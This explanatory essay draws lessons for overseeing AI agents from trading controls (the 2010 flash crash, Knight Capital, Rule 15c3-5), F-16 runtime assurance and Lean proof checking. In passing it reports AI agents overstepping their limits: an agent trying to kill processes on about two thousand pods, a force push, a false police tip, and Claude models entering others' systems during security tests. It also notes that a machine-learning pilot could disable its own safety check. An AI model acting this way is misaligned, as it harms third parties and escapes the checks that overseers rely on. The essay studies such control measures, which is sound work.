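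Prices were already down more than 4% that day on news of the European debt crisis, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies), worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of as many contracts had taken the same company more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading and programs that accounted for price and time.

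Trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within moments, probably bought the first batch of contracts and soon began to resell them. Their selling raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Then, in about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but their holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds.

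At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where E-minis trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders but cannot complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. The regulators' staffs also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during those five seconds, though we cannot tell from one episode what would have happened without a pause.

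The five-second pause did not depend on finding the cause, which nobody could have done in that time. The mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. The program was following its instructions, so checking it against them would not have revealed the fault. The fault was an instruction that ignored price, the kind of mistake Wiener had warned of fifty years earlier.

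In the market for individual shares, pausing made matters worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could assess the market before trading resumed. At about 2:45 many of these systems stopped at once. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much their firms could lose, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Others went back to trading by hand, but could keep up with only some of their usual shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

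So many buyers had gone that the only bids left for some sell orders were *stub quotes*, placeholder prices far from any realistic value, posted by firms required to quote both a buying and a selling price. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all of these trades. They could still do so because, in 2010, buyers and sellers exchanged money and shares three days after a trade, a delay that few of the irreversible actions open to an AI agent have.

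### Today's pauses

No market-wide pause took effect on 6 May 2010. According to SEC guidance, the lowest threshold at the time was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the Dow fell slightly less than that. In June 2010 the SEC approved pauses for single stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that exchanges had to stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes.

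Regulators have since replaced both sets of rules. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, on the SEC's website for investors, gives the current ones:

| Trigger | Pause |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All trading, 15 minutes (none from 3:25 p.m.) |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | All trading, 15 minutes (none from 3:25 p.m.) |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | All trading, rest of the day |
| One stock reaches the edge of its price band and does not move back within 15 seconds | That stock, five minutes |

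The price band extends a set percentage above and below the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade the stock below $95 or above $105. The percentage depends on the stock and its price, and many bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

A price band therefore slows trading and also does some checking. It compares the price of every trade with the stock's recent price, so it would have stopped a $40 share from selling for a penny. But it doesn't check whether the trader has permission to make the trade. A faulty program that buys the wrong shares at the market price stays inside the band unless its purchases move the price far enough.

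### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's account of its failure, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's system for sending orders to exchanges, called SMARS, divided each customer's order into smaller ones. Knight stopped using a SMARS function named Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once the smaller orders added up to the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

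In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. It installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

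From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, another Knight system sent a group of staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused flag set off Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending small orders long after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that their orders were complete, but did not pass this on to SMARS.

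SMARS generated millions of small orders from 212 customer orders. The small orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that included trades the system could not match to a customer's order. But the monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not display the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to run Power Peg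 too.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in about 2,700 seconds, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, and a person who took a minute to react would have faced positions of about $150 million. One of the controls the SEC found missing was software to compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. This check would have required only counting shares. For example, once SMARS had bought the 500 shares a customer wanted, any further order to fill that request would be a mistake.

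### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Knight was already legally required to have such controls. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and most of it had applied since July 2011. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), covers any broker with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject orders for shares that the customer may not trade, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or duplication of other orders.

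These tests apply to every order, whether a person typed it or a program generated it. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows a purely manual check only when a person also carries out the trade by hand, for instance by telephone and paper ticket. If the trade uses any electronic system, the check must be automatic.

The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so only the broker may adjust a limit during the day. A customer whose trading program has reached its limit cannot raise it. A broker may use another company's software, but that company must be independent of the customer whose orders the software tests. The one exception is that a broker may hand some of the regulatory tests, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and has better access to the people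 placing the orders. The first broker remains responsible for the result.

At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

### One order through the check

Suppose a customer's program sends an order to buy 4,000 shares at up to $50.20 each, when the lowest price on offer is $50.00. The order is worth $200,800. The customer has already bought $4,300,000 of shares that day and has $550,000 of orders waiting. The limits here are invented, because each broker sets its own.

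| Test | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 5% above the lowest offer, or $52.50 | $50.20 | Pass |
| Size | 10,000 shares | 4,000 shares | Pass |
| Duplicates | 5 identical orders in one second | 2 | Pass |
| Restricted shares | Not on the customer's list | Not on the list | Pass |
| Credit | $5,000,000 | $4,300,000 + $550,000 + $200,800 = $5,050,800 | Reject |

The order goes over the credit limit by $50,800, so it never reaches the exchange. If the program cuts it to 2,900 shares, the total comes to $4,995,580 and the order passes. A check that ignored waiting orders and counted only completed trades, as Knight's position limits did, would reach a total of $4,500,800 and let the original order through.

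The whole test consists of a few additions and comparisons, which a computer can finish in far less than a thousandth of a second.

The tests on single orders would have done little to help Knight. Its unwanted trades averaged about 100 shares, an unremarkable size. Knight had a price test, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, such as the 212. Only a test that added orders up, or detected that they were repeating, could have caught the fault quickly. The same is true of an AI agent that does damage through thousands of small actions, each of which looks harmless.

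### The chief executive's signature

The yearly certification is meant to make someone senior answer for the controls. Knight's chief executive signed one in March 2012, five months before the failure. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake.

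A more serious weakness was in the reviews behind the signature, where Knight's staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. They had a warning in October 2011, when one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

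Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The order was against only the firm, and the payment was less than 3% of the trading loss. Fear of such a loss probably does more than the rule to make brokers check their orders. That incentive is weaker for an AI developer when the harm falls mainly on others, such as the organisations whose systems Claude models entered during security tests.

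Brokers also still get the checks wrong. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists failings such as setting unreasonable limits and relying on another company's tools without understanding how they work. It also advises firms to make sure they reverse temporary changes to limits. These mistakes are easy to make because customers complain when a low limit blocks good orders, but a limit that is too high causes no trouble until it fails to stop a bad one.

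### Where numbers run out

Some limits on AI agents could work the same way. When the agent at Anthropic tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods, a limit of fifty pods per task would have stopped it without a second language model to judge the request. An operator could also cap the number of files an agent deletes or messages it sends to outsiders, and keep the running total where the agent can't change it.

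But a share order has only a few parts that matter, mainly the stock, the quantity, the price and whether to buy or sell, and brokers can write most limits in the same terms. The limits on what an agent is authorised to do often can't be expressed as numbers. A force push is a single command and the false police tip was a single form, so no sensible numerical limit would have stopped either.

An order can pass every pre-trade check and still be wrong. If a customer asks to sell 4,000 shares and a faulty program buys 4,000, the price and size may both be within the limits. An employee trading on inside information may place an order of ordinary size. Rule 15c3-5 would not have applied to the mutual fund's sale in 2010, because the rule does not cover ordinary futures. A similar limit for futures might well have allowed the sale anyway, since the fund did intend to sell 75,000 contracts. The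 rule partly addresses wrong orders that pass its checks by requiring that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. The staff or their software can then look for problems the limits could not detect, but only after the trade.

### AI agents in trading

FINRA first set out the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report for 2026. The risks listed in the report's section on generative AI, *GenAI*, include agents that act without human approval, agents that exceed the user's "actual or intended" authority, and chains of reasoning that are hard to trace afterwards. The section asks firms to consider where a person should be involved and how to track and restrict an agent's actions, but does not prescribe answers. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes the kinds of agents that brokers have begun to explore, including some that devise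 trading strategies and carry out the trades with varying amounts of human oversight.

Neither document creates new rules, and FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Since Rule 15c3-5 covers every order, an order from an AI agent must pass the same pre-trade checks as any other. These checks limit how much money the agent can commit, but they do not establish that the customer wanted the trade.

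FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) states that a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to a firm's systems, keeping detailed logs, making clear who can shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading and payment systems entirely. These are only suggestions, but FINRA has long experience with automatic order checks and does not treat them as enough to make an agent safe to trade. A firm that follows the suggestions gives up the speed that would make a trading agent useful.

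A less drastic approach is to check whether an agent is allowed to take a given kind of action. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) describe a separate gateway that compares each action with a signed list of what the agent may do. In their example, an agent with permission to look up share prices tries to place an order, and the gateway refuses. The agent cannot bypass the gateway as long as only a separate component holds the passwords needed to act. An early prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a simple task. If the agent is allowed to trade, the gateway would still need limits like a broker's, and it would have the same difficulty with an ordinary-looking order that nobody wanted.

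Lawmakers and lawyers have begun to ask who is responsible for orders placed by AI agents. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that in June 2026 Democrats on a House committee asked the SEC's chairman about agents that trade for ordinary investors, including the accountability of the companies that develop the AI. Some financial offences require *scienter*, a guilty state of mind. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks what could take its place if an agent commits the act and no person is behind it. Rule 15c3-5 largely avoids this problem. In the Knight case, the SEC had to show only that the firm lacked controls reasonably designed to stop its millions of mistaken orders, not that anyone there meant to send them.

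## Aircraft that carry a separate safety controller

A broker's software can protect a customer just by rejecting an order, but an aircraft in a dive will hit the ground unless something else takes the controls. Engineers therefore pair the check with a backup controller that can fly the aircraft to safety, an arrangement called *runtime assurance*. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify, which may be a machine-learning program or a human pilot, does the ordinary flying. A simple, verified monitor tests its commands and gives control to the backup only when recovery would otherwise become impossible.

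### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Sha's *Simplex architecture* as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast but untested program sorts the list, and a short routine checks that every item is still there and in the right order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slower program, which engineers have proved correct, sorts the original list. The final list is correct whether a program or a person made the first attempt.

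ASTM International, a standards body, applied this approach to unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), engineers focus verification on the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers. They can replace the complex controller without repeating that work. This would help AI developers a lot, since they release new models every few months.

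F3269 also covers aircraft with several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. These backups can conflict. For example, an aircraft that deals with the most urgent danger first may climb away from a hillside into a no-fly zone. Combining the backups into one system can prevent this, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it greatly increases the cost and time needed.

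### The rule and a worked example

Let x be the state of the aircraft, including its position and speed, and let u be the command that the complex controller has chosen. F(x, u) is the state that a model of the aircraft predicts for the next time step. S is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft within its safety limits from then on. The monitor follows one rule:

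If F(x, u) is in S, pass on u. Otherwise, use the backup's command.

S leaves out many states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not crashed, but it cannot stop in time.

If the aircraft starts in S, it stays there, because any command that passes the test leads to another state in S, and S is defined so that the backup's command does too. This argument does not depend on how the complex controller works, so it holds even if that controller is badly faulty. It assumes that the model is accurate and that the complex controller cannot alter the monitor, the backup or the sensor readings.

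Suppose that an aircraft is descending at 100 m/s over flat ground. Its backup is a pull-up that reduces the rate of descent by 40 m/s every second and takes effect after half a second. The aircraft loses 100 × 0.5 = 50 m during the delay and 100² / (2 × 40) = 125 m during the pull-up. It therefore needs 175 m, which is 1.75 seconds from the ground at its current speed. In general, the aircraft can recover if

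h ≥ v·d + v² / 2a,

where h is its height, v its rate of descent, d the delay and a the deceleration in the pull-up.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, it allows a command to keep descending at 190 m, because it predicts that the aircraft will be at 180 m by the next check. At 180 m, the same command would take the aircraft to 170 m, which is too low, so the monitor starts the pull-up and the aircraft clears the ground by 5 m.

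A person who needs two seconds to notice the danger, decide what to do and pull up must start much higher:

| Rate of descent | Height needed with a 0.5-second delay | Height needed with a 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 56 m | 131 m |
| 100 m/s | 175 m | 325 m |
| 200 m/s | 600 m | 900 m |

When an aircraft is flying at 100 m/s, it is too late to ask anyone for approval by the time the monitor acts. A rule that left time for approval would forbid a lot of low flying that is safe with an automatic backup.

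No such short formula describes S over mountains. The computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that the path stays clear and ends in a state known to be safe, such as circling at a safe height. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that, with such checks during operation, even the backup need not be verified in advance. If the backup proposes a plan that fails the check, the aircraft can follow the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

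The guarantee restricts what the complex controller may do. Engineers often can't calculate all of S, so they use a smaller set that they can prove safe, which makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce this problem for mobile robots by switching among several backup controllers, which gives the complex controller more freedom to act. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

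### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

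Auto GCAS backs up a controller that nobody can verify, the human pilot. It continually predicts the path of a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path, with a safety buffer, meets the ground, the system carries out the recovery and returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear. On the F-16, its only manoeuvre is a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity.

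Development had begun by 1983. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the air safety investigators' association ASASI, records "fierce resistance from the pilot community". Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force responsible for its fighters, reports that testing up to 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014 and had it on more than 600 of them by 2016.

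The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the higher count may be more recent. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in the spring of 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

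AFRL also states that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The 98% figure is an estimate based on earlier accidents. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the system as designed to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents. The number of saves since 2014 can't confirm the estimate without a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

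### How pilots came to accept it

The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second was that it not interfere with the pilot's work, and their last was that it prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. During development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its protection.

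In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would count as a false alarm by having them dive towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety and the timing of each recovery. From this, the designers derived the rule that an automatic pull-up is acceptable if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could succeed, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the worked example, the system could start its pull-up anywhere between 325 m and 175 m. A pilot with a two-second reaction time who meant to avoid the ground would have begun by 325 m.

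Few software agents produce such a clear sign that something has gone wrong. More false alarms are acceptable from Claude Code's classifier, because a wrongly blocked coding agent usually only has to try again, whereas a false pull-up can ruin a combat manoeuvre.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. Avoiding false alarms mattered most. The pilots had also seen the system work reliably in tests, and they knew its manoeuvre from their own training. Two arrows on the cockpit display move together as a pull-up approaches, so the manoeuvre does not surprise the pilot. Earlier systems had only sounded warnings, which cannot help an unconscious pilot. The interviews were qualitative, and the test pilots had far more experience with the system than an ordinary squadron would. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to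 the ground, or fly more aggressively because they expect the system to save them.

Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS pull-up, start one themselves, choose a smaller safety buffer for low flying or switch the system off. The off switch helped win their trust. It makes sense when the pilot is the person responsible for the flight, but a machine-learning pilot with access to it could disable the check on its own flying.

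Auto GCAS also leaves some dangers uncovered on purpose. It stays inactive during landing and refuelling, at very low speeds, and when a part it depends on has failed. If it stayed active after such a failure, a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

Even when the monitor works perfectly, it verifies only that the aircraft can still avoid the ground. That is just one part of what the pilot is authorised to do, so an aircraft that attacks the wrong target from a safe height passes every test.

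### Machine-learning pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has used it as a testbed for its Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019. Machine-learning programs fly the aircraft, and safety pilots on board can disengage them with a switch.

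*AI Just Flew an F-16 Through a Real Missile Attack*, by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, reports more than 60 test flights between December 2022 and early 2026. In September 2023 the AI fought a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. The programme kept the dogfight secret until April 2024. The two aircraft flew nose to nose, came within 2,000 feet of each other and reached speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. In early 2026 the AI evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile, although the article's title calls the attack real. According to MiGFlug, the safety pilots have never had to use the switch.

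This record is encouraging, but 60 flights are too few to show that takeovers would be rare. If the AI needed a takeover on 5% of flights, the chance of 60 flights without one would be 0.95^60, or about 5%. Commercial aviation requires much stronger evidence. Hobbs and colleagues give its threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours, which no test programme could demonstrate by flying alone.

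The switch may also be of little use in the most dangerous moments. If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet of a collision course in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot would need to intervene well before that, or rely on limits that engineers had built in.

DARPA's AI agents are now moving to prototypes of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The prototypes have no safety pilot on board. A person on the ground could still order an aircraft to break off, but an automatic monitor would control it in the last second before a collision.

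### Guaranteed safe AI

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", a May 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, proposes a similar approach for AI in general. Under the proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The world model plays the same role as F in the monitor's rule, and engineers would derive S from the limits the specification sets.

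Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Ammann recalls in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such a "gatekeeper".

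The programme has since given up much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised machine learning, and moved £18 million to its mathematical tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems, such as energy grids, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that ARIA could no longer assume developers might withhold the riskiest models from the public. A gatekeeper can't contain a dangerous model that people can also use without it. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

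In December 2026 Safeguarded AI had £59 million in backing and was due to finish at the end of 2027. It is building open-source tools that let groups of AI agents write software and prove it correct. A small program checks the proofs. Eight security projects share £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann still lists a main controller with a monitor and a backup as a possible application, though ARIA's current projects concentrate on security.

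### Who writes the safe set?

The main objection to extending runtime assurance this far is that nobody can write S for open-ended work. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) support using simple, well-understood guards around AI, but they call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". A guard needs well-defined safety requirements to detect failures. Many guards would also need AI, because a guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest surrounding such guards with simpler ones, until the outermost layer is conventional engineering that people can fully assure.

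Open-ended work lacks much of what the monitor's rule requires. To apply the rule to the false police tip, a computer would have to predict what detectives might do with the tip, and someone would have to define which outcomes were acceptable. The computer would also need a backup action. An agent can usually stop, but stopping after it has sent the form doesn't retract the statement.

Some work on a computer does have a usable safe set. An operator could let an agent delete files only while a separate system holds a copy of each one. The backup action is then to restore the copies, and a simple program can confirm that the copies exist. This would protect a company's data from deletion, but it would not stop an agent from e-mailing the data to a stranger.

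Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, accepts part of the objection. She writes that as AI agents take over finding proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and people must audit these carefully. Safeguarded AI is therefore funding tools that help people state what they want and show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification. Other tools would compare what happens in operation with the world model's predictions and raise an alarm if the two differ. If this works, a small team could oversee a much larger group of agents by reviewing specifications instead of actions.

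ARIA has also chosen a field, cybersecurity, where the objection is weaker. Its call for projects covers only code that runs on hardware and receives data over a network or similar connection, and ARIA argues that this bounds the possible routes of attack. That makes a specification feasible, but it doesn't settle whether anyone could write one for an assistant that deals with the public.

Ammann's thesis does suggest that a broader specification could set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Nobody would then have to list every acceptable action. Such a specification could in principle have ruled out the false tip, because an agent that did nothing would not have sent it. But the world model would have to predict that submitting a form on a web page could mislead a homicide investigation, and its auditors would have to notice if it didn't.

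## AI-written proofs checked by a small program

The specification for a mathematical proof is the statement of the theorem. Whether the proof meets it depends only on logic, so a fairly simple program can check the proof without a world model. Such checking became urgent in 2026, when AI systems began to write proofs much faster than mathematicians could read them.

The most popular checker among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language for theorems and proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Lean checks *formal proofs*, which spell out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). People used to write these proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years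 of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### How Lean checks a proof

A small part of Lean called the *kernel* accepts or rejects each proof. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* uses a short theorem about the word "and" as an example. One way to write it is:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
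  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. For any two claims A and B, if "A and B" is true, then "B and A" is true. The letter h is a name for the assumption that "A and B" is true. The second line is the proof. Lean expands it into a more detailed form, which the kernel checks roughly as follows:

1. The proof may use h, which counts as a proof of "A and B". It splits h into h.left, a proof of A, and h.right, a proof of B.
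2. It joins them again in the other order. Under the rule for "and", a proof of B paired with a proof of A is a proof of "B and A".
3. The kernel compares this result with the statement. They match, so it accepts the proof.

If the second line kept the two parts in their original order, the result would be "A and B" and the kernel would reject it. A deep theorem needs far more steps, but the kernel checks them all by the same fixed rules.

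The kernel's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long an AI took to write it, or whether the AI was trying to deceive its users. A user can even replace the second line with the command "by grind", which makes Lean search for a proof automatically, and the kernel then checks whatever the search finds. If the kernel has no bugs and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, the miss rate is zero, compared with 11% for Claude Code's classifier on the planted commands. The kernel does reject many correct arguments, because mathematicians leave out steps they consider obvious.

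Checking is also fast. Lean's main library, mathlib, has about 2.5 million lines, and one of the newer kernels checks all of it in about 100 seconds (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). That is about 25,000 lines a second, while the AI that wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem averaged about 14 lines a second. The comparison is rough because lines vary in difficulty, but checking is fast enough that it wouldn't slow the AI down.

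A very large proof does need a large computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean in mathematics, reports that Anthropic asked its author to look at the 13 million lines. The author put them in a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in theory delete files, and soon ran out of memory. Although this outsider had the complete proof, they could not in practice verify it until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

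### Who checks the checker?

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 one such bug made Lean's kernel accept a false proof, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report, as de Moura recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Users can guard against bugs by checking a proof with several kernels written by different people, because a mistake in one is unlikely to be in the others.

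*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a stronger protection. Breitner, who works on Lean, supervised Claude as it wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche never accepts a false statement. The official kernel checked that proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's work. The proof assumes, as most mathematicians do, that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. It doesn't cover the compiler, which turns con-leche into a form a computer can run. To reduce the risk of a compiler error, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking method.

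Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one, and a single command runs a proof through all of them. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, people rushed to check it with con-leche. Breitner writes that some people had worried AI agents might exploit a kernel bug instead of writing the proof, but that he had not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

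### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026), OpenAI said that the model had fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

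OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena confirms that none of the three had Lean code.

This is weaker evidence for Lean than it looks. The other two withdrawals followed from the first, so the three amount to a single error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so even if code made no difference, that error had a better than even chance of being in one of them. A better reason to trust Lean is that its kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign, and no later Lean proof could have used the result without either including a valid proof of it or openly assuming it.

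This is important because some of the papers build on others. For example, the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research at this level.

A manuscript can come with Lean code even though the kernel has not checked its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise and described the code only as accompanying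 the papers, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the main result had been checked.

### Checking the statement

The kernel checks that a proof matches a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

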